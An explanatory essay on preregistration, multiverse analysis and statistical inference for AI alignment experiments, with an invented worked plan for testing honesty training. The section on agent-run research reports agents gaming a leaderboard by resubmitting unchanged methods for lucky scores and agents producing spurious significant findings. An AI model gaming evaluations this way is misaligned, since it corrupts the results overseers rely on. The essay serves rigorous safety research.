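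## Whether running everything can replace preregistration

The team behind the sales experiment can protect its result in two ways. It can preregister one judge prompt, one threshold and one rule for refusals, and report the result of that analysis. Or it can score the stored replies in every defensible way and publish all the results. AI agents have made the second option cheap. The ten management papers in *When AI Analysts Disagree* cost between $28 and $96 each. But the two safeguards block different errors, so a team that can run everything still has reason to preregister.

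| Threat | Does one preregistered analysis block it? | Does running everything block it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an analysis after seeing the results | Yes | Yes, within the published set | A log of every run |
| An arbitrary but honest choice | No | Yes, by showing what the other options give | Better measurement or theory |
| A biased set of specifications | There is no set to bias | No | Fixing the set before any results exist, and letting critics add to it |
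| Hidden earlier search | Only if the data are new | No | New data |
| A bad measure | No | No | Human labels, controls, a different experiment |
| Selection among whole experiments | Only if researchers register and report every experiment | No | Repeating the winning experiment on new data |

Choosing an analysis after seeing the results misleads readers because they never see the alternatives. A preregistered plan prevents this by fixing the analysis in advance. Publishing a full multiverse can replace preregistration against this threat because it shows readers the alternatives, but only for the choices it includes. For example, if a team tests a model's honesty in insurance and car sales scenarios, then drops the insurance scenarios because the model was honest in them, readers can't detect the omission from the curve for car sales.

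Neither preregistration nor running every specification improves a bad measure. If the judge model scores enthusiasm as deception, all 24 ways of scoring the replies will probably share that error, and a preregistered plan will only commit the team to it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in fields where results are hard to verify, hypotheses need discriminating experiments, controls and independent replications, and that faster analysis without them produces plausible false positives. The sales team could check the judge by asking people to label some of the replies, or by giving it replies that are enthusiastic but known to be honest.

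### A plan is still one path

The main argument for running everything is that a preregistered analysis can be just as arbitrary as any other. Simonsohn and colleagues wrote in 2015 that if different valid analyses lead to different conclusions, an ordinary plan commits researchers blindly to one conclusion, whereas a specification curve shows what the conclusion depends on. For example, a team that preregistered one of Zhang's 12 judge prompts could have followed its plan honestly and reported that 13% of DeepSeek V3's replies were harmful, or 38%, depending on the prompt it chose.

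A specification curve can also shorten disputes. Simonsohn and colleagues pointed out that instead of four letters criticising the hurricane study, the journal could have printed nearly 1,700, each with a different specification that made the effect go away. It could also have printed 37 replies with specifications that kept the effect. They thought one curve in the original paper would have been better.

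But a researcher who writes the list of specifications after seeing the data can still bias it by padding it or ruling out options with unwelcome results, and an agent with a persona tends to choose specifications that suit the persona. The list therefore needs to be preregistered, as a single analysis does.

### The one-dollar experiment

In 2023, Horton, Filippas and Manning, who used language models as simulated participants in economic experiments, argued that preregistration suits traditional experiments, which are expensive to run. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they argued, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" (quoted in Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

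Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion and argues for preregistration. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruitment, payment and ethics review limit how many versions anyone can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to vary. Experiments on AI agents are easy to rerun and leave many choices open, so researchers can try many versions without the final paper showing it. Preregistration partly replaces the practical limits that constrain experiments on people. Vaccaro compares this to meta-analysis, which combines published studies. Reanalysing the literature takes very few resources, yet registries of planned reviews such as PROSPERO have wide support because reviewers have so much freedom in choosing studies and outcomes.

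The one-dollar argument has some force if readers who doubt a result reword the prompt and run it again, because a result that depends on one wording will not last long. A related objection is that machine learning researchers already publish their code, which makes their experiments easy to verify. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the final version and doesn't show which prompts, models and settings the researchers tried first. Reviewers with deadlines are also unlikely to test many alternatives. Vaccaro's argument is stronger for most published work, especially for alignment experiments that involve training, which few readers could repeat for a dollar.

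### Anchoring in 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, people's tendency to let an initial number pull their later estimates towards it, to show how much freedom researchers have. The simulation combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules, for a total of 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

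For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, none or the reverse. They could even have picked three favourable models from different families and reported a consistent effect, which would have looked like evidence of robustness.

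Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The range probably exaggerates how much freedom a researcher has when testing one clearly stated claim. Testing whether a Gemini model shows anchoring answers a different question from testing whether a Llama model does, so the options are not equivalent in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms. Many researchers would also average over the five questions instead of reporting one. The range also depends only on its two most extreme values, so it doesn't show how many specifications gave each answer.

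The simulation also supports the rival safeguard of running every specification, which revealed how much the results differed. If Vaccaro had preregistered one of the 2,430 specifications and run only that one, the result would have been honestly reported, but readers would not have known how different the others were.

### Objections to preregistration

The most serious practical objection is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. This is hard with human participants because their data take months to collect. But a researcher can run an AI experiment, register the version that worked and run it again, all in the same day.

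Vaccaro's proposed template therefore asks how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. It also asks for:

- the exact model version and the full text of every prompt
- the sampling settings and the limits on tokens, time and retries
- the version and prompt of any judge model
- the rules for refusals and unreadable replies
- a statement that data collection has not begun.

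A dishonest researcher can lie on the form. Vaccaro responds that a false record makes deception riskier, especially if researchers must also share their raw outputs. This may deter some people, but it can't prove that nobody searched for a favorable result.

Another objection is that preregistration favours significance tests, when research on AI behaviour often needs estimates or predictions. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register an estimand, an error measure or a held-out test as easily as a p-value. Others worry that strict plans would discourage the accidental discoveries behind some of the field's most important findings, but researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory and test the interesting ones in a new preregistered study. That second study often costs very little with AI models. Horton and colleagues saw this low cost as a reason to skip preregistration,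 but it also removes much of the burden of preregistering.

Vaccaro concedes that planning takes work and sometimes commits researchers to an analysis they later recognise as inferior. They can change it if they disclose and justify the change, as Gringras did in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between researchers who preregister and those who don't.

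### Registering the whole set

Researchers can preregister their analysis and also run every defensible specification. In 2015, Simonsohn and colleagues proposed that researchers preregister their specification curves and so commit to every specification they consider valid. Vaccaro suggests that researchers running AI experiments likewise preregister a list of models, prompts and settings, and a rule for combining the results, such as a specification curve, a pooled estimate or the worst case. A study that registers three models and reports all three is much better evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that worked.

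Registering a multiverse prevents the first threat in the table and makes the second visible. It also stops researchers from changing the specifications once they know the results, though their choice of specifications can still reflect what they hoped to find. Registering the rule for combining results matters as much as registering the specifications, because otherwise a team can still pick the summary it likes.

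The plan can let some choices depend on pilot results, as long as the researchers write the rules for those choices before the pilot. Vaccaro allows for stages, with rules such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, or switching to harder questions from a backup set if it exceeds 90%.

AI agents can reduce the paperwork too. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped design experiments, wrote the scripts and monitored the runs. Before opening the random seeds for each experiment, the researchers preregistered it and computed a hash of the plan (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). They also tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on real results. If each experiment in a long series can have its own plan, the work of writing plans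 is a weak excuse for leaving one out.

Registering a set of specifications gives less protection when the data already exist, because people may choose the set knowing what earlier analyses found. Gao and Xiao's agents fixed each set before estimating any alternatives, but they already knew the published result. Earlier analyses of the same data may also have influenced what researchers now consider standard.

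### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, start from this weakness. Preregistration protects a traditional experiment because the data don't exist when the researchers commit to the plan. A language model that is already available can produce the data at any time, before or after registration. Their solution is to run the registered experiment on a model that does not exist yet:

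1. The researchers develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. They preregister all of it, along with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. They run the registered experiment on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researchers could wait for a model that suits them. The rules can list eligible model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on unreadable replies.

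Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, a model judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available, were AI-generated. In the other, it read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers ran 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of the diaries.

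On the reviews, 73.9% of the combinations that hacked one model failed on the next, and on the diaries 72.7% did. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own protocol in March 2026. On the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed.

The reported 72.7% for the diaries is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so the next random guesser would miss it 69% of the time, which is close to the reported figure. Many of these hacks may have been luck, which a fresh set of diaries would have exposed without a new model. Thomas and colleagues used a low threshold to detect small shifts, and also report results for other thresholds. Still, about a quarter of the hacks carried over in both tasks, and a prompt that pushes most models in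 the same direction will probably push the next one too.

Both tasks use the model as an instrument for measuring reviews or diaries. An alignment experiment often studies the model itself, so replacing the model changes the estimand. If this year's model deceives customers and next year's doesn't, the first result may have been a fluke, or the developer may have fixed the problem. The protocol works best for claims about language models in general. A team with a claim about one model could instead register its plan and then have someone else write new scenarios.

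### Replaying the agent

When an AI agent has done the searching, researchers can also reset the agent and watch it search again. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

To correct an agent's p-value, Gunsilius and colleagues draw many smaller random samples from the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They class a sample as favourable if its p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and as unfavourable otherwise. They then rerun the agent from scratch on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

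Let *u* be the reported p-value, *a*₁ the share of favourable samples on which the agent chooses the analysis again, and *a*₀ the share of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

*ua*₁ / (*ua*₁ + (1 − *u*)*a*₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, *a*₁ equals *a*₀ and the p-value stays the same. Suppose the reported p-value is .02 and the agent chooses the analysis again on 40% of favourable samples but only 10% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is .008/(.008 + .098), or about .075, which is no longer significant.

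In 99 simulated trials of an employment programme with no effect, the agent's own p-values were significant 98% of the time. After the correction, 5.1% of the results were significant, about the rate a valid test should give. The agents sometimes tried to correct for multiple tests themselves, but this didn't solve the problem because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

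The correction took 640 reruns for each of these analyses. In 19 of the 99 trials, the agent never chose the original analysis again, so the correction gave no estimate. The method also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and didn't change it afterward. If a person rejects the agent's first three findings and asks for another, rerunning the last prompt won't detect that selection. Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying the whole analysis in the prompt would avoid the agent's selection, but would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

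### What journals can infer from robustness checks

A journal editor usually sees only the checks an author chose to report. Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* models the value of those checks when tests are easy to run, building on a 2026 paper with Nic Fishman.

In the model, a hypothesis is true with probability π. Each reasonable test supports it with probability α if it is false and β if it is true. The author runs *n* tests and submits *k* favourable ones, and the editor doesn't see *n*. The relevant probability is that of finding at least *k* favourable results in *n* tests. If the hypothesis is false, this is Pr[Bin(*n*, α) ≥ *k*], where Bin(*n*, α) is the number of favourable results in *n* independent tests. If it is true, β replaces α.

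The table applies this with π = 0.5, α = 0.05, β = 0.6 and a journal that requires three favourable tests.

| Tests the author ran | Chance that a false hypothesis qualifies | Chance that a qualifying hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 8% | 93% |
| 100 | 88% | 53% |

The submitted checks look the same in every row, but when the author has run 100 tests, they barely change the editor's initial estimate of 50%.

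*Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by Fishman and Sekeres, also accounts for the effort each test takes and lets the author decide when to stop. According to a summary by dyb, they estimated that AI agents make testing about 172 times faster, based on a single timing of an agent that reproduced a result in 14 minutes and a human benchmark of 40 hours. To keep the same rate of false discoveries, a journal would need about 7,000 favourable checks instead of 50. According to dyb, they meant the 7,000 as a sign that counting checks no longer works. Fishman and Sekeres want authors to commit to the full list of specifications in advance, and journals to audit the record of what the authors ran.

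Sekeres shows why an audit helps. If the editor picks one test at random from the full list and it is favourable, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises from 50% to 92% in the example above. Three favourable random tests raise it to 99.9%. These figures don't depend on how many tests the author ran, because the author didn't choose which ones the editor would see. But the list has to exist before anyone knows the results, or the author can fill it with tests that pass.

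### A robust result from the wrong experiment

Even checking the whole list fails if the author can choose among hypotheses. Suppose a journal publishes a claim when at least *h* of its *M* specifications are favourable, and a researcher examines *J* false hypotheses. The chance that at least one qualifies is

1 − (1 − Pr[Bin(*M*, α) ≥ *h*])^*J*.

With 20 specifications, a 5% false-positive rate and a requirement of at least five favourable results, a false hypothesis qualifies only 0.26% of the time. A researcher who tries 100 false hypotheses has a 23% chance that at least one qualifies, and a researcher who tries 1,000 has a 92% chance.

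These calculations assume that tests are independent, which Sekeres calls a failing of the analysis. Specifications of the same data are usually correlated, so the assumption overstates how often a false hypothesis qualifies and understates how many specifications it passes when it does. If all the specifications agreed perfectly, a false hypothesis would qualify only 5% of the time, but it would then pass every specification. A researcher who tested 20 false hypotheses in independent experiments would have a 64% chance of getting a perfect specification curve for at least one of them.

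Real specifications fall somewhere in between, and many are closely related. When specifications are closely related, selection among experiments can be a bigger threat than selection among specifications, and a multiverse analysis of the selected experiment won't detect it. The sales team could run its experiment on cars, insurance, phones and holidays, find a large effect for one of them by luck, and publish the results from all 24 ways of scoring that product's replies. Readers would also need to know about the experiments on the other three products.

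### The best of 150 methods

AI agents now run whole experiments in large numbers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic had agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model and competed on a leaderboard that combined scores from three to five benchmarks.

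The winning score was the best of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. Preregistering each method would not remove this bias. The agents did something close to that by writing a short paper on each method, without results, and freezing it before training began. This stopped them from changing the rationale afterwards, but the method with the top score is still likely to have benefited from luck.

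The agents' cheating followed the same logic. A monitor found cheating in the records of 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this resubmission "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

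Chen and colleagues dealt with the selection by testing on new measures. They hid one benchmark from the agents, and on all ten problems the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer provide an independent test of the ones they chose. They tested those with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversations, which they had not used for selection. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length. Luck therefore does not explain the improvement, although it probably inflated the leaderboard scores.

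The comparison with people is weaker because the agents could learn from each attempt, while the 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison.

In a further experiment, an agent tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time with Petri scores as the target. The best reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri scores guided the search, the 65% could be biased upward in the same way as the leaderboard scores. Confirming it would require an audit the agent had not optimised for.

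### If every paper came with a multiverse

In February 2026, Jessica Hullman asked in a blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, how much more readers would learn from the average paper if an AI agent produced a multiverse for it by default. Hullman doubts that the extra results would settle many disputes, because researchers who disagree about one analysis have no reason to agree more easily on a whole set. Hullman also warns against using a multiverse to put off hard decisions about theory.

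Readers would sometimes learn which analytic choice to argue about, as with the finance claims that a single choice decided. For other claims, they might see little more than the percentage of specifications that support the claim, which can change greatly when another AI model does the analysis.

Journals could easily use such percentages as a pass mark. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that automated checks for robustness and preregistration can help human reviewers but should not decide which papers count as good science. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that authors will build robustness tests into the whole research process, because this will be the best way to pass automated review. These tests would catch many fragile results before publication. But an author who can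 run a multiverse on every idea can also keep only the ideas that pass, and Sekeres's audits can't detect this search across hypotheses.

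## A worked plan for one alignment experiment

This experiment and all its results are invented. It follows on from the sales experiment. The team's small open model sometimes gives customers deceptive answers, so the team has devised an extra stage of training to make it more honest. The experiment tests whether this training lowers the rate of deceptive answers.

The team trains 12 models from the same starting point, each with a different random seed. Six get the extra stage and six do not. The two groups are the *arms* of the experiment. The team then varies four choices.

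| Fork | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sales prompt | Four wordings of the instruction to the model | 4 |
| Scenario set | Car sales, or insurance sales | 2 |
| Refusals | Count them as honest, or drop them | 2 |
| Judge and threshold | Judge A at 50 or 70 points, judge B at 50 or 70 points, or judge C, which answers only yes or no | 5 |

That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 specifications. Each scenario set contains 200 customer questions, so the models write 12 × 4 × 2 × 200 = 19,200 answers. Three judges score every answer, for 57,600 judgements. Applying the thresholds and refusal rules requires no further model calls.

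### The order of work

1. **Fix the estimand.** The team wants the average change, across training runs, in how often the model deceives an ordinary customer.
2. **List the forks.** An AI agent that will not judge the options lists as many as it can, before any model has answered a question.
3. **Screen the options.** A second agent and a person rule on each option and give reasons. They reject a prompt that threatens the model with replacement, because it would change the estimand. They also reject a keyword search for lies as invalid, and they fix the training recipe because varying it would take too much compute.
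4. **Register the set.** The plan names the 80 specifications, the rejected and fixed options, the 12 seeds, the judge versions and the test.
5. **Run it.** The team assigns the seeds to the two arms at random, trains the models, and collects the answers and judgements.
6. **Log everything.** The log includes pilot runs, crashed runs and every prompt that anyone tried.
7. **Test jointly.** The script runs on made-up data first, and then once on the real data.

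The published guidance on multiverse analysis supports most of this order. Short and colleagues add that researchers should decide at the start what the multiverse is for. This team wants to reach a conclusion about the effect and learn which choices could change it.

The two rules for handling refusals can give different deception rates. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 answers and never refuses. After the extra training, it refuses 50 times and lies in 20 of the other 50 answers. If refusals count as honest, the deception rate falls from 40% to 20%. If the team drops refusals, the rate stays at 40%. The first rule measures how often a customer hears a lie, and the second measures how often the model lies when it answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) drops refusals when measuring deception because a refusal contains no claim to check against the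 truth. The team keeps both rules but registers that it will report each one separately, along with the refusal rate.

It also measures whether the answers are coherent and whether the models retain their knowledge of the products, because training can damage a model in ways that look like a change in its behaviour. Domingues and colleagues track coherence and capability for the same reason.

The plan has to cover failed training runs too, or the team could discard a run because they disliked its result. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) offers a good precedent. It kept a run with an answer-format problem in the main analysis and reported the results without that run in a separate check.

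The plan also covers hardware. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that switching to another type of graphics processor could change a model's outputs from the first training step. If one arm ran on newer machines, the team could mistake a hardware difference for an effect of the method, so it uses the same type of machine throughout. It also runs the conditions in random order, as Krishnamachari (2026) recommends in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, so that one arm doesn't get all the morning runs. The team stores the judges' full inputs and outputs because, as Vaccaro warns, a provider can change a model without changing its name.

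### Twelve models, not 19,200 answers

The experiment has 19,200 answers but only 12 independent training runs. The method acts on a whole model, so the same random variation in training affects all the answers from that model. Treating those answers as independent is *pseudoreplication*. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and claims a sample of a million, despite having observed only one run.

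Chance alone can make training runs differ widely. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same recipe and measured how often it admitted failing to solve one. The rate ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 34% to 49%. The training rewarded correct answers but not admissions of failure, which probably explains why the admission rate varied so much more. Deception may vary in the same way if training does not directly reward honesty.

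The differences between seeds are often smaller. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless data with five seeds per setting. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another.

Suppose the team's method does nothing, the average deception rate is 40%, and individual models vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is less than in Feng and colleagues' 20 runs. In one specification, each arm has 6 × 200 = 1,200 answers. A test that treats the answers as independent puts the standard error of the difference at

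√(2 × 40 × 60 / 1,200) = 2 points.

Adding the variation between models gives

√(2 × 10² / 6 + 2²) ≈ 6 points.

The first test would therefore give a significant result about half the time, even though the method does nothing. Adding more questions per model would raise that rate, because it would shrink the 2 points and barely change the 6.

Using the same seed in both arms may not rule out chance differences between them. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset and compared it with a control that had the same seed and settings. They say this means training randomness can't explain a difference between the two. But when Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs and small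 differences can grow. Domingues and colleagues trained on fixed examples, so their results may vary less between runs, but one run per dataset can't show whether they do.

Saved copies of a model from one training run, and repeated samples of a trained model's answers, should not be counted as extra training runs. The saved copies are repeated measurements of the same run, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them that way. Repeated sampling measures only the randomness in the model's answers. *SHARD* (2026) used it because the project lacked the resources to retrain every model, and acknowledged that it does not replace retraining.

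### Shuffling the labels across models

The joint test has to shuffle the labels "with the method" and "without the method" across the 12 models, keeping each model's answers together. Shuffling the labels across individual answers would split up answers from the same training run, and the results would vary far too little from one shuffle to the next.

1. In each specification, the team subtracts the average deception rate of the six models without the method from that of the six with it.
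2. It averages these differences for each judge, then averages the three judges. Judges A and B each appear in 32 specifications and judge C in 16, so a plain average would give judge C half the weight of the others.
3. It relabels the models in all 924 possible ways, choosing six of the 12 each time as the ones "with the method", and recalculates the average. The p-value is the share of these results, including the real one, that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

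Swapping the two arms in any relabelling gives another relabelling whose difference has the same size but the opposite sign. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/924, or about .002. With fewer models, this minimum is higher.

| Models per arm | Possible relabellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | .100 |
| 4 | 70 | .029 |
| 5 | 252 | .008 |
| 6 | 924 | .002 |

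With three models per arm, the test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, whether the team runs 80 specifications or 80,000, because the team would be reanalysing the same six models, which adds no relabellings.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which tests a training method for repairing computer code, shows how much p-values can differ depending on whether we count programs or training runs. Comparing one trained model per arm on 9,087 faulty programs gave p-values below 10⁻²⁸. An exact test with three training runs per arm gave .10, the lowest p-value possible with so few runs.

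The worst model trained with the method beat the best one trained without it on all four measures, so the exact test's p-value of .10 is not a null result. A t-test on the same runs gave p-values between .003 and .008, but it assumes that results across runs are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that. The method probably works, and a few more runs would have let the exact test show it.

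Pairing the models by seed also changes the limit, because the team should then swap labels only within pairs. Six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 relabellings and a smallest p-value of .031. Five pairs allow 32, so the p-value can't fall below .0625. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) reports that its result could not be significant even if all five of its seeds favoured the same condition.

A test that can reach a p-value of .002 may still miss a real effect. If scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 10 points, six models per arm give the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points. Ten per arm, which Krishnamachari calls a practical minimum, would lower that to about 13. The team can estimate the variation beforehand by retraining the ordinary model a few times. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring the same object twice to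 learn how precise a ruler is. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

### Adding the training recipe

The 80 specifications all use one training recipe. Testing three recipes as thoroughly would require 36 models (12 per recipe), 240 specifications and 57,600 answers. The team would shuffle the labels separately within each recipe.

A smaller design spreads the original 12 models over the three recipes, with two per arm in each. Each recipe's four models can be split between the arms in six ways, so the test has 6³ = 216 relabellings and a smallest p-value of about .009. This design can show whether the method works on average across the recipes, but two models per arm are too few to show reliably that it fails under one of them. If the team can't train 36 models and its question is about the method in general, this may still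 be a better use of 12 than training them all in the same way.

### Three possible results

Before seeing any answers, the team registers that a change of less than 5 percentage points in either direction is too small to matter. The table shows three invented results as changes in percentage points, where a negative number means less deception with the method.

| | Robust | One judge | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
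| Change according to judge A | −24 | −24 | −2 |
| Change according to judge B | −22 | −1 | 0 |
| Change according to judge C | −20 | +1 | −1 |
| Average of the three judges | −22 | −8 | −1 |
| Specifications with less deception | 80 of 80 | 52 of 80 | 47 of 80 |
| Joint p-value | .004 | .14 | .85 |

**In the robust case**, the team reports that the method lowered deception by 22 points in this model with this recipe. It publishes the specification curve and the 12 models' average deception rates:

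- without the method: 29, 36, 40, 43, 47 and 51%
- with the method: 8, 13, 17, 20, 25 and 31%

Swapping the 31% model for the 29% model gives the only choice of six models with a lower average than the real one. These two choices and their mirror images make up four of the 924 relabellings, so the p-value is 4/924, or .004.

The deception rates will probably depend on the threshold, even if the difference between the arms does not. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the threshold for misalignment from 50 to 90 changed the measured rates, but the pattern before and after training stayed the same. The team also has people label a sample of answers, since the three judges could make the same mistake. If the refusal rate rose sharply, the team has to report that in the headline.

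**In the one-judge case**, the registered test found no significant effect, and the team has to report that first. It then reports the three judges separately, because the average of −8 describes none of them. Domingues and colleagues also average the changes found by two judges from different companies. This reduces the influence of either judge but can hide a disagreement like this one.

The share of specifications that show the effect is a poor guide here too. Only judge A found the effect, and it accounts for 32 of the 80 specifications, or 40%. If only judge C had found it instead, the share would have been 20%, although one judge in three would still have found it.

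Next, people who don't know which model wrote each answer label the answers on which the judges disagree. They might find that the method taught the models to add "please check the details yourself" to the same lies, and that judge A scores those answers as honest. The team would then report that the method changed the wording, but that they have no good evidence it reduced deception. If the labels instead supported judge A, the team could call the 24-point drop promising, but would still need to confirm it in a new registered experiment with newly trained models, because they chose that judge after seeing the results.

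**In the null case**, the team can't conclude that the method doesn't work. The 90% confidence interval from the 12 models runs from −11 to +9 points, so the method could still be quite helpful or quite harmful. To claim that any effect is too small to matter, the team would need the whole interval to fall between −5 and +5. If models vary by 10 points, that would take at least 23 models per arm, even if the measured difference were zero. The team should report the experiment as inconclusive and give the interval in the abstract.

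*Credit Without Ground Truth* had the same problem with three seeds per arm. One training method scored 2.3 points below its control, within the registered equivalence margin of 3 points, but the test could not establish that the two were equivalent (p = .43).

Claims that something never happens need the same caution. If a behaviour appears in none of eight training runs, it could still occur in up to 37% of runs, according to the 95% interval in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

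### A reviewer's checklist

Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to have reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried and whether they planned their robustness checks or added them afterwards. Krishnamachari has released an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that checks a draft against the advice in the tutorial, so researchers can look for some of these problems before they submit. The signs below are reasons to ask for more information, and some have innocent explanations.

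| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A tiny p-value from two or three trained models per arm | The test probably counted answers as independent |
| "Five seeds" that turn out to be five sets of answers from one model | Nobody knows whether retraining would give the same result |
| Hundreds of specifications that vary only the scoring | The result may be robust to scoring and still depend on one lucky training run |
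| Fewer models in the results than in the plan | The researchers may have dropped runs with unwelcome results |
| A plan with no record of pilot runs | The researchers may have found the result first and registered it afterwards |
| Robustness checks that all agree, with no list of what else was possible | The researchers may have shown only the checks that suited them, a risk that Götz and colleagues point out |
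| A percentage of supporting specifications with no breakdown by fork | Near-duplicates or one influential choice may account for the figure |
| One judge, or an average over several | The effect may exist only according to one judge |
| No exact judge version, or a change of version partway through | The judge may have scored the two arms differently |
| Less deception but more refusals or less coherent answers | The method may have made the model less willing or less able to answer |
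| "No effect" with no confidence interval | The experiment may have been too small to find one |
| A claim about a training method from a single recipe | The method may work only with that recipe |
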